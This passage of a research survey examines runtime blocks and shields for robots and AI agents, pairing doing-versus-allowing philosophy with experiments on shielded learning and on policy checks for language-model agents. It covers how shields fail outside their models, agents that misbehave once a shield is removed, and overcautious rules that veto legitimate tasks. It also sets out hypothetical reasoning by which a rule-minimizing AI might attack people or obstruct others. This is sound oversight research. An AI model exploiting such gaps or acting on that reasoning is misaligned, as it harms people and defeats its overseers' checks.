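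The fault-only rule handles this case correctly because it depends on speed and distance. The shield does too, provided its model includes the robot's momentum, because it can veto idling. The designer of a simpler filter could get the same result by requiring permission for continued movement.

Staying still can do harm too. In one of Bennett's examples, an agent is sitting on another person's chest. Any movement would let her breathe, but if the agent stays still, she will suffocate. Most people would say that the agent kills her by staying there. The same would apply to a robot that stopped on top of someone, and "stay where you are" would then be the worst null response a block could substitute.

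Causing a death by staying still isn't always doing harm. Quinn imagines that dust is settling on an electric circuit and will set off an explosion that kills Bill unless Henry moves. If Henry stays still, he seems only to allow Bill's death. Bennett's account counts this as doing harm, because almost any movement would have saved Bill. So a designer can't fix the filter by treating stillness as always harmless or always harmful.

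Quinn's train raises a further difficulty. Suppose a warehouse robot could stop a conveyor belt on which a worker's sleeve has caught, but leaves it running because it needs the next parcel. By Quinn's reasoning, the robot is doing harm because the belt is serving its purpose, yet a filter on commands would have nothing to check. Even a block that monitored idling would need the robot's reason for leaving the belt running, and a learned policy may not contain anything that clearly counts as a reason.

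### Letting go of the rope

Letting go of the rope is an action, and it removes something that protects a person. According to *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Quinn and Bennett treat all such cases as doing harm, while Foot is usually read as treating them all as allowing it. Other philosophers put them in a third category, and surveys by Christian Barry and colleagues suggest that many people do too.

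Jeff McMahan thinks that removing a protection counts as allowing harm only if the agent provided it and it either needs the agent's continuing effort or has not yet started to work. Otherwise, removing it is doing harm. If a robot is holding a climber up with its own rope and lets go, it withdraws aid and so allows harm. If the climber has tied a rope to the railing and the robot unties it, the robot does harm.

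McMahan's original examples contrast an enemy who removes a safety net with a firefighter who moves one, so their different motives might be influencing our judgment. Woollard compares two cases with the same motive. In both, a man needs a net to save his wife, Violet, from a burning building, and taking it will leave another person to hit the ground. Woollard thinks the man may take the net if it is his own, but not if it belongs to the other person.

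Under the rule assumed here, the governor is stricter than the doctrine in that it blocks the robot from letting go even if the robot owns the rope and needs it to save two other people. The example moral shield is too lenient, because neither of its rules applies to a person hanging on a rope. Once the robot has dropped the person into the water, the shield's rescue rule requires the robot to save them.

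Woollard suggests that two distinctions matter here, between action and inaction and between doing and allowing. People hesitate to say that someone who takes away a net merely allows a death, because doing so is an action. A veto on commands follows the distinction between action and inaction. To follow the distinction between doing and allowing, the block would need information about who owns the rope, who tied it and whether it would hold without the robot. A designer could write rules about these facts, but a robot's sensors are unlikely to detect ownership.

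### A breach now or a breach later

A ban on pushing people can concern the robot's next step or its whole working life. Hammerton draws a distinction of this kind between moment-relative and moment-neutral rules. Three versions of the ban lead to different designs:

- At each moment, do not push anyone at that moment.
- Act so that you never push anyone.
- Act so that you push as few people as possible over time.

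A filter that checks only the next action enforces the version about each moment. A shield enforces the "never" version, which can rule out harmless acts. For example, it might stop the robot from driving onto an empty bridge at full speed, even though doing so hurts nobody, because someone could step out and the robot would be unable to brake in time. But most people would agree that a driver should not set off with failing brakes, so looking ahead seems a reasonable part of taking care not to do harm.

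Neufeld's method of counting violations follows the version about pushing as few people as possible. It lets an agent break a norm once to avoid breaking it twice later, but never to prevent breaches by others. D’Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, reports that several philosophers defend a duty to minimize one's own breaches. Others think that agents should reduce their future wrongs only by permissible means. A shield fits this more cautious view because it never permits one violation to prevent another.

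Past actions complicate matters further. Nathan Hanna discusses someone who poisoned a teapot in the morning and can still warn the person who will drink from it in the afternoon. If the poisoner can either warn that person or save five strangers from drowning, it seems the poisoner must give the warning, although normally one should save the five. But the poisoner may not drive over an unconscious person to deliver the warning, even if five people are about to drink the tea. Preventing a harm one has already set in motion seems to matter more than ordinary rescue but less than not doing harm now.

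None of the five designs gives priority to people the robot itself has put in danger. If the robot has accidentally knocked one person into the water and two others have slipped in elsewhere, the moral shield's rescue rule applies equally to all three. To give the first person priority, the block would have to record whom the robot had endangered.

Hammerton argues that deontologists, who believe in duties that don't depend only on results, face a trilemma about constraints. Their theory may be a form of consequentialism that gives each agent its own goal, it may fail to single out an action in cases where common sense does, or it may imply, against most people's intuitions, that numbers don't count morally in the usual way. Designers of runtime blocks face the first two problems. A method that minimizes the agent's own violations looks much like consequentialism with a personal goal, and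 a shield gives no guidance when it has no action left to permit.

### Reversing the ranking

The moral shield's example ranking puts rescue above waiting, which reverses the traditional doctrine. Many people's intuitions strongly favor the doctrine when the numbers are equal, as a case from Frances Kamm shows. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander could turn it onto a track with five others. If killing were no worse than letting die, either choice would be permissible. Kamm thinks it is clear that the bystander must leave the trolley alone. The dilemma at the bridge has one person on each side, so the same reasoning would forbid the crossing.

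Putting waiting first changes only what happens in the dilemma. The shield then removes only the step onto the bridge, so the robot can take any of its five other actions and may look for another route.

If the robot has not yet learned a ranking, Baum and colleagues have it pick one of the two duties at random. Their algorithm makes a new choice at every step, and the robot can still push after waiting but cannot undo a push, so the random choice strongly favors pushing rather than giving the two lives equal chances. If the robot is equally likely to pick either duty and the conflict lasts for five steps, it will wait the whole time only if it picks "wait" five times in a row, which has a probability of 1 in 32, or about 3 percent.

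A fixed ranking also ignores how many people are affected. If rescue ranks above waiting, the robot would push three people off the bridge to reach one swimmer. If waiting ranks above rescue, it would let a hundred people drown to avoid pushing one. Many deontologists reject both results. D'Alessandro describes a moderate deontology on which killing one person to save one other is wrong, but killing one to save a million may be acceptable. A designer could approximate this by adding a rule such as "if at least a hundred people are in the water, rescue them" and ranking it above waiting. Adding the rule to the logic would be easy, but someone would have to choose the number.

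### When a block prevents a rescue

Suppose a robot's policy has learned to save people, and the robot sets off across the occupied bridge toward the swimmer. The block vetoes the move, and the swimmer drowns. The robot has allowed the death. It is less clear whether the designer also only allowed it, because the designer built the obstacle that stopped the rescue.

In a similar case from McMahan, a person learns that an accountant has misunderstood an instruction and is about to give away 10 percent of the person's income to save lives in a poor village. The person phones to stop the payment. Phoning is an action, but this seems clearly to be a case of allowing harm, because the person is only withholding help that has not yet arrived. By the same reasoning, designers who stop their own robot from rescuing the swimmer allow the swimmer to die.

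The answer could change if the robot belonged to someone else. If the swimmer's family had bought it as a lifeguard and the manufacturer installed the block in an update, the manufacturer would be more like a person who removes someone else's net. Matthew Hanser puts such cases in a separate category, preventing people from being saved. He thinks preventing a rescue is as bad as allowing harm if the resources used for the rescue belong to the agent who prevents it, and worse if they don't.

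A designer who lets the robot push people resembles Quinn's passenger, who kills because the train carries out the passenger's purpose. A robot that follows a rescue-first rule likewise carries out its designer's purpose, so a designer who accepts the doctrine of doing and allowing seems to have a stronger reason to prevent the push than to permit the rescue.

But the designer chooses the rule before anyone knows who will be on the bridge and who will be in the water. D'Alessandro endorses Charlotte Unruh's view that when a behavior doesn't increase anyone's risk in advance, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it. If swimmers outnumbered the people on the bridge in most dilemmas, a rescue-first rule might lower the risk for everyone who uses the bridge. On this view, the doctrine would not forbid the designer to adopt that rule. This defense would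 not work if some people were much more likely to be on the bridge than in the water.

Woollard argues that how the distinction between doing and allowing applies to designers and users depends partly on norms and conventions that people have yet to establish. If a town advertised its robot as a lifeguard and dismissed its human lifeguards, swimmers would have a reason to rely on the robot. If a veto then stopped the robot from rescuing someone, the town could not excuse the failure by saying it had never promised to help.

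### Whether the distinction deserves a place in the rules

James Rachels doubts that the distinction matters in itself. In his best-known example, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same but finds his cousin unconscious under the water and watches him die. Rachels thinks that Jones behaves as badly as Smith, and concludes that killing is no worse than letting die when everything else is equal.

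Shelly Kagan rejects this inference, because a factor can matter in some situations without making a difference in every pair of cases. But he also attacks the distinction between doing and allowing, arguing that proposed tests for it fail. According to one test, an agent does harm if the victim would have been better off had the agent never existed. Suppose a king refuses to feed his younger brother, who has squandered his inheritance. The brother starves, but he would have been king himself if the elder had never been born. The test implies that the king does harm, although he clearly only allows it. Any test that designers program will probably misclassify some cases too.

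Quinn replies to Rachels by separating how hard an act is to justify from how bad it is when unjustified. The police can justify entering a home without permission more easily than an ordinary citizen can, but an unjustified break-in by the police is at least as bad as one by a citizen. Similarly, Smith and Jones may be equally wicked even though killing normally takes more to justify than letting die. Quinn's reply fits runtime blocks well because they have to determine what is permissible, not how much blame an agent deserves.

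Carlsmith, in *Shouldn't it matter to the victim?*, raises an objection that applies even if someone finds a perfect test for telling doing from allowing. Maria will die unless she reaches a hospital soon. In one version, Wilfred is lying injured by the road and will die unless she stops to help. In another, he is healthy but stuck on a narrow bridge, and she can get through only by running him over. Under the doctrine of doing and allowing, Maria may save herself in the first version but must die in the second. Yet if she saves herself, Wilfred dies in both versions, and Carlsmith thinks he has no reason to care whether someone kills him or lets him die. If the difference matters to neither Wilfred nor Maria, it is hard to see why it should decide whether she may save herself.

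Quinn would answer that Wilfred's authority over his own body is at stake. If others may kill him whenever they stand to gain more than he would lose, his body in effect belongs to the community. Frances Howard-Snyder objects that this doesn't explain why the protection should cover doing harm in particular. Society could also give people some authority by protecting the upper half of the body and not the lower half. Woollard tries to answer this objection by arguing that people own their bodies and belongings only if others may not impose harm on them, and if they don't always have to use what they own to help others. The first condition supports a constraint against doing harm, and the second supports a permission to allow it.

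This is a good reply to Howard-Snyder, but it only partly answers Carlsmith. People have reason to want authority over their bodies throughout their lives, but it is less clear that this authority is worth anything to Wilfred at the moment when he will die whichever way Maria chooses.

When the agent is a robot, Woollard's reasoning supports the doctrine's constraint against doing harm more clearly than its permission to allow harm. The person on the bridge owns their body whether a human or a machine is about to push them. Kamm similarly argues that reasons based on the victim's moral status apply to machines, but reasons based on the agent's point of view may not apply to machines without experiences. The permission to allow harm protects the agent's claim to its own body and life, and a robot presumably has no such claim. Its owner may have one, but delivering a parcel on time matters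 much less than saving a life. This suggests that a robot must not push anyone and has a stricter duty to rescue than a person would.

Carlsmith objects only to the idea that the distinction between doing and allowing matters in itself. He allows that it may help divide responsibility, build trust or make rules easier to enforce. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues limited what each self-driving car is responsible for partly for a similar practical reason, which was that a wider duty to help would have made the calculations unmanageable. A designer could therefore build the distinction into a block without settling whether it matters in itself.

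### Whether avoiding harm makes a machine safe

D'Alessandro argues that an AI system could follow a respectable deontological theory and still be dangerous. He is mainly concerned with very capable systems and disasters as serious as human extinction. Moderate deontologists hold that the reasons against harming people are much stronger than the reasons for benefiting them. Everyone who is born suffers to some extent, so a system that applied this principle strictly might conclude that creating people is wrong.

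He also discusses the paralysis argument of Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill. Ordinary actions, such as driving to work, slightly change when other people conceive children, and therefore which children are born. Those children will suffer and cause harm, so the driver has helped to cause that harm. Someone who does nothing merely allows whatever harm occurs. If doing harm is much harder to justify than allowing it, it seems everyone should do as little as possible. D'Alessandro thinks Unruh's point about risk answers this argument, but he warns that a machine might not follow the more sensible version of the theory.

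Such a machine might still attack people under an agent-relative constraint, even though the constraint would seem to forbid killing them to stop them from having children. In D'Alessandro's example, the machine expects people to use it to create huge numbers of new beings, which it considers a terrible wrong. If its rule is to minimize its own future wrongs, it might attack people now to prevent this. If it may commit no wrongs in the process, it might still try to persuade humanity to stop reproducing.

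These scenarios require a powerful system that draws extreme conclusions from a theory and acts on them, which a block on a delivery robot does not do. But a rule to minimize one's own future wrongs is also dangerous in simpler machines. A robot that would break fewer rules if people stayed away from the bridge might learn to obstruct the entrance, unless another rule forbade it.

One proposal for making such a system safe is to add strict prohibitions. Like a runtime block, these would let the system follow its moral theory unless the recommended action broke a safety rule, in which case it would take the best remaining option. D'Alessandro objects that nearly every action has some chance of causing serious harm, so a ban on all risk would leave the system unable to act. A threshold for acceptable risk avoids that problem, but it doesn't help the system choose when every option exceeds the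 threshold. For example, a system that has to choose between causing a thousand deaths and causing human extinction must be able to recognize that extinction is worse.

The relative threshold that Jansen and colleagues use for probabilistic shields solves part of this problem, because it always permits the least risky action. But it compares actions only by their probability of breaking the rule. If one action carries a 10 percent chance of one death and another a 9 percent chance of a thousand deaths, and any death breaks the rule, a shield that permits only the safest action will permit the second. To prevent this, the designer has to specify how bad each violation would be, which brings back the weighing of outcomes that a simple veto seemed to avoid.

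## What blocking costs in competence

A runtime block can make a machine worse at its task in four ways:

- It can veto harmless actions because its model is too cautious.
- It can leave a task unfinished by closing every route to the goal, for example when someone is always standing on the bridge.
- It can slow down or distort learning, because the agent never finds out what the vetoed actions would have led to.
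- It can leave the agent dependent on it, so that the agent behaves badly once someone removes the block.

Researchers have observed all four costs, but in many experiments machines performed better with a block. In most of those experiments, breaking a rule also made the machine lose points or spoiled its task, so the block prevented failures as well as violations.

### Learning with a shield

In 2018, Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields in four simulated domains, in which agents learned with and without a shield:

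| Domain | Task | Time to compute the shield | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid worlds | Visit marked regions in order without crashing | Under 2 seconds | On the smaller of two maps, the shielded agent tended to learn faster, and only unshielded agents earned negative rewards |
| Car | Drive clockwise around a block without hitting a wall | 2 seconds | The shielded car learned faster and never crashed, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end |
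| Water tank | Save energy without letting the tank overflow or run dry | Under 1 second | Both agents found the best policy, but the shielded one found it much sooner |
| Pac-Man | Visit every field of a small maze without touching the ghost | Under 7 seconds | The shielded player cleared the maze from the first game |

The shield had one advantage in these comparisons because it started with a model of the environment, which was exact in the grid worlds. The unshielded agent had to discover every danger by running into it.

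The way a shield intervenes can reduce an agent's competence. In the larger grid world, which had 15 by 9 fields and a moving obstacle, Alshiekh and colleagues varied whether the agent proposed one action or a ranked list of three, and whether it received a penalty when the shield corrected it. Only the shielded agent that submitted a ranked list and received no penalties found the best path, while the others settled on a worse one.

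Alshiekh and colleagues don't explain this result, but their design suggests two reasons. If the agent proposes only one action, the shield replaces a forbidden proposal with an arbitrary safe action, which may lead away from the goal. Penalties change what the agent is trying to maximize, so it may learn to avoid places where the shield often corrects it, even if the best path runs through them.

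### The best policy that the shield permits

Some learning algorithms converge, which means that with enough experience they arrive at the best policy for any Markov decision process. Alshiekh and colleagues argue that these algorithms still converge with a shield, because the shield and the environment together form another Markov decision process. If s is the combined state of both, its transition probabilities are:

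- P′(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, a) if the shield permits action a
- P′(s′ | s, a) = Σ<sub>b</sub> q(b | s, a) P(s′ | s, b) if it does not, where q(b | s, a) is the probability that the shield replaces a with b.

For the learner, a forbidden action simply has the effects of its replacement. The argument requires q to stay the same, so it does not cover shields that change during training, like those in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026). These shields adapt to new data, but the agent has to explore beyond the actions they currently allow to collect it, which creates a trade-off between safety and exploration.

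The algorithm converges to the best policy in the combined process, where no forbidden action has effects of its own. This policy can't get more reward than the best policy without a shield, and it gets less if every optimal unshielded policy relies on a vetoed action. In the earlier delivery example, a shield that forced a ten-step detour would lower the best possible reward from 0.91 to 0.83, however long the robot trained.

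Könighofer and colleagues use a delivery drone that must not crash into buildings to show how blocking can reduce competence. In each cell, the wind has a 5 percent chance of pushing the drone off course. A shield that allowed no risk made the drone fly all the way around a building, which lowered its final reward. Shields that allowed a 3 or 5 percent risk over the next 20 steps let it fly between the buildings, slightly further from the walls than the unshielded drone.

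The drones with these more lenient shields also earned more than the unshielded drone. The unshielded drone could have flown the same route but had learned a shorter, riskier one, so this result is consistent with the argument about convergence. Convergence is guaranteed only with unlimited experience, and in practice a shield can help by leaving the agent fewer bad policies to try. But Könighofer and colleagues warn that a restrictive shield can also hinder the agent, because experience of unsafe states can help it generalize.

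*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers agents that learn from recorded data instead of exploring. With little data, the shielded agents learned cautious policies that earned just above zero, but the average of their worst 1 percent of runs was still better than the unshielded agents' overall average. With more data, the shield did not prevent agents from learning near-optimal policies. However, every unsafe state in the four benchmarks carried a negative reward and no safe state did, so avoiding danger also avoided penalties. A shield would probably reduce rewards more in a task where an agent had to pass through a dangerous state to reach the largest ones.

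Making an agent keep returning to a goal may barely reduce its performance. *Follow the STARs* (2025) describes a shield that adjusts a trained policy to do this while keeping any finite stretch of behavior almost as likely as before. Because later rewards are discounted, the total reward also stays close to the original. The proof assumes that the agent can still achieve its goals from every state, so it doesn't cover the performance lost by keeping an agent away from danger.

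### Hidden states and removing the shield

Agents often can't observe everything that matters, such as whether someone is around the next corner. The shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) therefore keeps track of every state the agent might be in. It permits an action only if the agent can stay safe afterward and still reach its goal, whichever of these states is the real one. The shield needs a model of which changes of state are possible, but not of how likely they are.

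Carr and colleagues tested these shields on six small grid tasks, including a maze of hidden traps. An unshielded agent moving at random hit a trap after about 12 steps. With a shield, it reached the exit in about 47 steps. Shielded agents reach the goal more often, so they have more successes to learn from, which helps explain why they learn faster.

Some unshielded agents received a list of the states they might be in. They learned faster than those without the list but still made unsafe choices, and the shield improved learning more. Much of the shield's benefit therefore came from ruling out dangerous actions and dead ends, not just from the extra information.

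The shield helped much less in a task where the agent had to reach a door while avoiding a faster robot. It rarely blocked anything because most of the agent's options were safe, and ruling out dead ends did not direct the agent to the door. An agent that moved at random reached the door only 8 percent of the time with the shield, compared with about 1 percent without it.

To study dependence, Carr and colleagues trained agents with a shield and then removed it, either suddenly or gradually. The table gives the number of episodes with a violation, averaged over the six tasks, for agents that trained for 5,000 episodes:

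| Shield | During learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Kept throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Phased out | 27 | 5 |

Agents whose shield was removed all at once had never experienced the results of many forbidden actions, so they had to learn to avoid them afterward. When the shield was removed gradually, its probability of intervening fell slowly from 1 to 0. This let the agent learn from occasional mistakes while the shield still prevented most of them, and the agent's rewards stayed close to those of an agent that kept its shield.

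Phasing out an overly cautious shield is a good way to use it for training. Carr and colleagues suggest this for cases where a violation is unfortunate but not critical. Even gradual phasing out led to some violations, so it would not be acceptable for a robot that might push someone into the water.

### Repairing rules while the agent runs

A shield may block every route to the goal because its model is wrong. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, deal with this by repairing the specification while the agent is running. Their specifications list assumptions about the environment separately from the rules for the agent. When something happens that breaks an assumption, the software pauses the agent and takes these steps:

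1. It weakens the assumption until it fits what happened.
2. It checks whether the agent can still guarantee all the rules.
3. If not, it weakens the rules until the agent can.
4. It computes a new shield, and the agent continues.

One test environment is a mine with a pump. The pump must run when the water is high but stay off when there is methane, because running it then might cause an explosion. The original specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. When they do, the two rules conflict, and the software changes the first rule so that the pump has to run only if the water is high and there is no methane.

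The agents trained while the assumption held, and the researchers then tested them in an environment that broke it. Rewards were negative, so a number closer to zero is better:

| Controller | Average reward in the test | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Learning agent without a shield | −672 | 0% |
| Learning agent with a fixed shield for both rules | −747 | 0% |
| Learning agent with a repairing shield | −765 | 100% |
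| Fixed controller that follows the repaired rules, without learning | −1,018 | 100% |
| Agents trained to limit violations, without a shield (two methods) | −780 and −691 | 1% |

The agent scored about 93 points lower with the repairing shield than with no shield, but it did much better than the fixed controller. The agents trained to limit violations obeyed the rules perfectly during training but almost always failed once the environment changed.

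The second environment was the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine has to reach divers without running out of oxygen. In the test, oxygen ran down twice as fast below a certain level. With a fixed shield based on the old oxygen model, the submarine failed and scored nothing. With the repairing shield, it never ran out of oxygen and scored about 59. With a shield that had the correct model from the start, it scored about 76. The agents trained to limit violations also avoided running out of oxygen but scored only 20 to 22, because they had learned to be very cautious.

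Success in these tests means obeying the repaired rules, so a perfect score is less impressive than it sounds. In the mine, no controller could have obeyed both original rules. In Seaquest, the software kept the rule about oxygen and gave up some of the duties to reach divers. That may be sensible in a game, but in a real rescue the same choice would determine who is abandoned. Georgescu and colleagues make each change readable so that people can inspect it, but they would also need to decide in advance which rules the software must never weaken.

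### Checks that raised task success

Language-model agents usually do not learn while they work, so blocks reduce their competence mainly by causing tasks to fail. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, found that blocking improved performance instead. They used the airline tasks in τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers under a written policy. The airline's tools carry out forbidden changes, such as cancelling a booking against the policy, without reporting an error. The benchmark then counts the task as failed because the final database is wrong. Of the failures they observed, 78 percent were silent ones of this kind.

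Reddy and colleagues added four simple checks that compare each proposed change with the database. With these checks, gpt-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, completed 42.0 percent of its attempts, up from 29.6 percent. A second set of runs, three times as large, gave almost the same gain. The share of tasks the model solved in all five attempts rose from 8 to 26 percent. A stronger model, gpt-5.2, improved from 61.2 to 71.6 percent, but they did not repeat that test.

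Most of the gain came from the 26 of 50 tasks in which a check blocked something. Success on these rose by 19.2 points, which accounts for about 10 of the 12.4 points gained overall. In one task, a customer gives false information to get a cancellation. Agents with the checks solved it in all 16 attempts, while agents without them solved it at most once.

The checks also failed in several ways:

- **Wrong vetoes.** The check on cancellations was right all 161 times it blocked a call, but the check on baggage was right only 2 times out of 42.
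- **No recovery.** In one task, the agent kept running into the same refusal and failed all five attempts.
- **Nothing to prevent.** In τ²-bench's retail tasks, the tools already reject many forbidden changes. Success there fell from 62.5 to 57.8 percent, within the range of chance, largely because a faulty check blocked corrected calls.

Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, found a similar pattern with rules that software had extracted from the policy documents. Success on airline tasks rose from 39.2 to 47.6 percent with their block. That difference could be due to chance, but the share of tasks solved in all three of three attempts rose significantly, from 23 to 37 percent. Success on retail tasks fell slightly, from 52.4 to 50.2 percent, which could also be due to chance.

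With the block, Yu and colleagues' airline agent made only a third as many changes to bookings. When the agent ran on Llama-3.3-70B instead, the block reduced changes from 1.65 to 0.11 per attempt, while success rose from 22.8 to 46.8 percent. An agent that changes almost nothing can succeed this often only if many tasks require it to change nothing. The airline results are therefore good evidence that blocks prevent damaging changes, but weaker evidence that they help agents complete useful work.

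### Checks that lowered task success

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, tested a larger rule set on τ²-bench's airline, retail and telecom tasks with five Qwen models. The success rate fell from 72.7 to 68.9 percent when the block refused calls without giving a reason. When the block named the broken rule and added a hint, the rate was 70.9 percent, not significantly worse than without a block.

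This block had less to prevent. Without it, the agents carried out forbidden changes in at least 28 of 1,390 attempts, or 2 percent. In Yu and colleagues' airline runs, 66 percent of the changes broke a rule. The two groups used different models and rules, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the difference may explain why one group found a gain and the other a loss.

Sankar and colleagues also found that agents rarely met the missing requirement and carried out the action after a refusal. They did so in 5.5 percent of cases when the refusal came without an explanation and 9.1 percent when it came with one. A block could help more by proposing a permitted version of the call, such as a refund to the original payment method. The researchers searched for such repairs after the runs had ended and found one for 88 of the 252 refusals caused by a wrong value. They have not yet tested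 whether giving agents these repairs would help them complete more tasks.

The largest losses came from rules that blocked actions the tasks required. On DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, Sankar and colleagues let the agents read records but not change them. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9 to 5.9 percent, but success on ordinary tasks also fell, from 53.1 to 12.5 percent. Agents succeeded as often as before on telecom tasks, which rarely required changes.

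A legitimate action can also look exactly like an attack. In one task from Yu and colleagues, a user asks a banking agent to pay a bill stored in a file. The account number appears only in the file, where an attacker could have planted it. Their rule allows payments only to accounts that the user has named or paid before, so it blocks the real account as well as an attacker's. Across the banking tasks, the rules lowered the success rate from 79 to 71 percent when there was no attack. In the worst affected of the four sets of tasks, the rate fell by up to 76 percentage points.

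Other losses result from mistakes in the rules. While developing their system, Yu and colleagues found that one extracted rule blocked every tool until the agent had identified the customer, including the tools for identifying customers. Another refused 95.9 percent of the calls it applied to in successful runs. They now look for such mistakes by checking each rule against the tools and replaying it on records of earlier runs, which requires no new tests with agents.

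Specific rules seem to reduce competence less than broad ones. With Sapien, which writes a new rule set for each task, agents completed 43 of 80 runs, compared with 45 without any rules. Tiffany and colleagues explain that a rule writer who can only allow or forbid a whole tool will often forbid a risky tool, such as email, while Sapien can allow it with limits. Sapien's failures often occurred because it wrote the rules before seeing the data and mispredicted how the task would go, or because it left out a tool the agent needed.

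*Permission Denied* (2026) separates tasks that a rule set makes impossible from tasks that it only makes harder. On 82 coding tasks that were still solvable under strict permissions, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 82.5 percent of attempts without the restrictions and 79.3 percent with them. The cost of running the model rose by 24 percent, from $41.65 to $51.67, so the success rate alone would not show most of the burden.

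### When a block is worth its cost

A veto improves performance when the action would have spoiled the task and the agent then finds a permitted way to finish, or when the right outcome is to do nothing. It reduces performance when the action was part of a good solution. The measured effect therefore depends heavily on which tasks researchers choose. On eight airline tasks picked for their many violations, Reddy and colleagues' checks raised success by 30 points instead of 12. A developer should therefore estimate the effect by counting how many harmful and how many legitimate actions the block would have vetoed in the machine's own work.

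For learning agents, the case for a shield is strongest when mistakes are common, serious and easy to model. But in most of the experiments the agent was penalized for breaking the rules, so they do not show what happens when breaking a rule would raise its score. The Pac-Man agent that was forbidden to eat ghosts is an exception, and it lost about a quarter of its score. Developers who want a block for moral reasons will often need to forbid actions that would benefit the machine, because those are the actions that most need a rule.

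Several other comparisons are missing. Reddy and colleagues did not test whether reminding the agent of the rules, or asking it to review its plan, would have worked as well as blocking. They also did not separate the effect of the veto from that of the accompanying explanation. A block that refused every change would show how much of the airline gain comes from inaction. None of these studies of language-model agents trained a model behind a block and then removed the block, so they do not show whether such models would become as dependent on it as Carr and colleagues' agents did.

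## What can be verified and what the proof leaves out

The strongest argument for runtime blocks is that a proof can cover every situation a model allows, while experiments cover only the situations researchers tried. A learned policy is often a neural network with a huge number of internal values, which nobody can read as a list of rules and which change whenever the agent trains further. A block can be small enough for a computer to check completely. The water tank's shield, for instance, came from a game with only 602 states. The proof for a block also still holds after the policy changes.

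The proof protects people only if everything around it is also right:

- The specification has to forbid the right things.
- Perception has to supply true labels, such as "occupied" or "person".
- The abstraction has to include everything the environment can do.
- The computation has to finish.
- The enforcing code has to behave as the proof assumes.

### Rules and labels

A proof shows that a machine obeys its specification, but the specification may not match what people wanted. Suppose a designer proves that the robot at the bridge never enters an occupied field, and somebody then gives it a ladder to carry. The ladder sticks out into the next field and knocks people into the water, although the robot still obeys its specification.

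Finding such mistakes requires validation, which compares the rules with human judgment. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) describes an "ethical Turing test" proposed by Anderson and colleagues, which gives the machine an ethical dilemma and compares its choice with an ethicist's. The test could expose a bad rule, but only in the dilemmas somebody thought to include, and ethicists disagree about cases like the one at the bridge.

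A shield also depends on correct labels. Könighofer and colleagues point out that a shield can keep an agent out of every state marked "collision" but can't ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly. Suppose a delivery robot passes 500 people a day and its camera misses one in 10,000. It will miss someone about every 20 days, and the shield may then let it drive into the space where that person is standing because its software has labeled the space empty.

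Designers can include missed detections in the model, but this makes the shield more cautious and much harder to compute.

### Behavior outside the abstraction

A shield's guarantee holds only while the environment behaves as its abstraction allows. In the game that Alshiekh and colleagues construct, if the environment does something the abstraction rules out, the game moves to a "paradise state", where the agent has won whatever it does next. They argue that the agent only needs to play correctly in environments that fit the abstraction.

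In the water tank example, the abstraction assumes that at most 1 liter flows out each second. Suppose a pipe bursts while the valve is closed, and the level falls from 50 liters to 40 in one second. The abstraction rules this out, so the game enters the paradise state, where every action counts as winning. A shield that follows the construction exactly will then let the agent keep the valve closed until the tank runs dry. This doesn't contradict the proof, which applies only while the outflow stays within the assumed limit.

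A burst pipe reveals that the abstraction is wrong, so a designer could add an alarm or a fallback action, but the original proof doesn't show that either would work. A slow leak is harder to notice because the abstraction records the level only in whole liters.

### Sets of probabilities

Probabilistic shields require more accurate models, because an incorrect probability can invalidate the guarantee even if the model includes every possible event. Designers often estimate these probabilities from data. If a drone has flown through a gap 100 times without crashing, the simplest estimate of the crash risk is zero, which is probably too low.

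In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) replace each exact probability with a range. They assume an opponent chooses the probabilities within these ranges, and build a shield that keeps the risk of a violation below a limit p whatever the opponent chooses.

The ranges come from a standard statistical method, the Clopper–Pearson interval. For an event that has not occurred in N trials, the upper end of the range is

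1 − (τ/2)<sup>1/N</sup>,

where τ is the permitted chance that the range misses the true value. With 100 safe flights and a τ of 5 percent, the risk of a crash could be as high as 3.6 percent. But the shield needs all its ranges to be right at once. If the model has 1,000 possible transitions, τ has to fall to 0.005 percent to keep the total chance of an error below 5 percent, and the upper end rises to about 10 percent.

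The shield also keeps a budget for the risk that remains. It permits an action only if the average budget afterward, in the worst case, is no larger than the current one. A violation counts as a budget of 1. This solves a problem from the earlier four-step task, in which action B carries a 10 percent risk, action A carries none and the limit is 10 percent. If the agent chooses B first, the budget v that remains if nothing goes wrong has to satisfy

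0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × v ≤ 0.1.

So v is zero, and the agent has to choose A from then on. The simpler shield would have let it choose B four times, with a 34 percent risk.

Suppose the data place B's risk only between 6 and 14 percent. The robust shield then has to use 14 percent, so the agent may choose B with a probability of at most 0.1 ÷ 0.14, or about 71 percent. More data would narrow the range and let the agent choose B more often.

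Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy the shield permits stays within the limit for all probabilities in the ranges. Under further conditions, the shield also permits a policy that earns almost as much as the best safe one. The safety guarantee holds in the real environment with the same confidence as the ranges, which was 95 percent in their experiments. If the ranges miss the true probabilities, the shield may permit more risk than it should.

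No amount of data can show that something never happens. Whoever builds the model must therefore know in advance which transitions are possible, or assume that each one has at least some minimum probability. A danger rarer than this minimum can be missing from the model.

The researchers tested the method on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world with bombs and Pac-Man. They used a simulator to draw between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state. When data were limited, shields based on simple estimates often exceeded the permitted risk, although their agents often earned high rewards. The robust shields stayed within the limit, but their agents earned less until there were enough data. In one version of Pac-Man, the smallest samples left the ranges so wide that no shield could meet the requirement.

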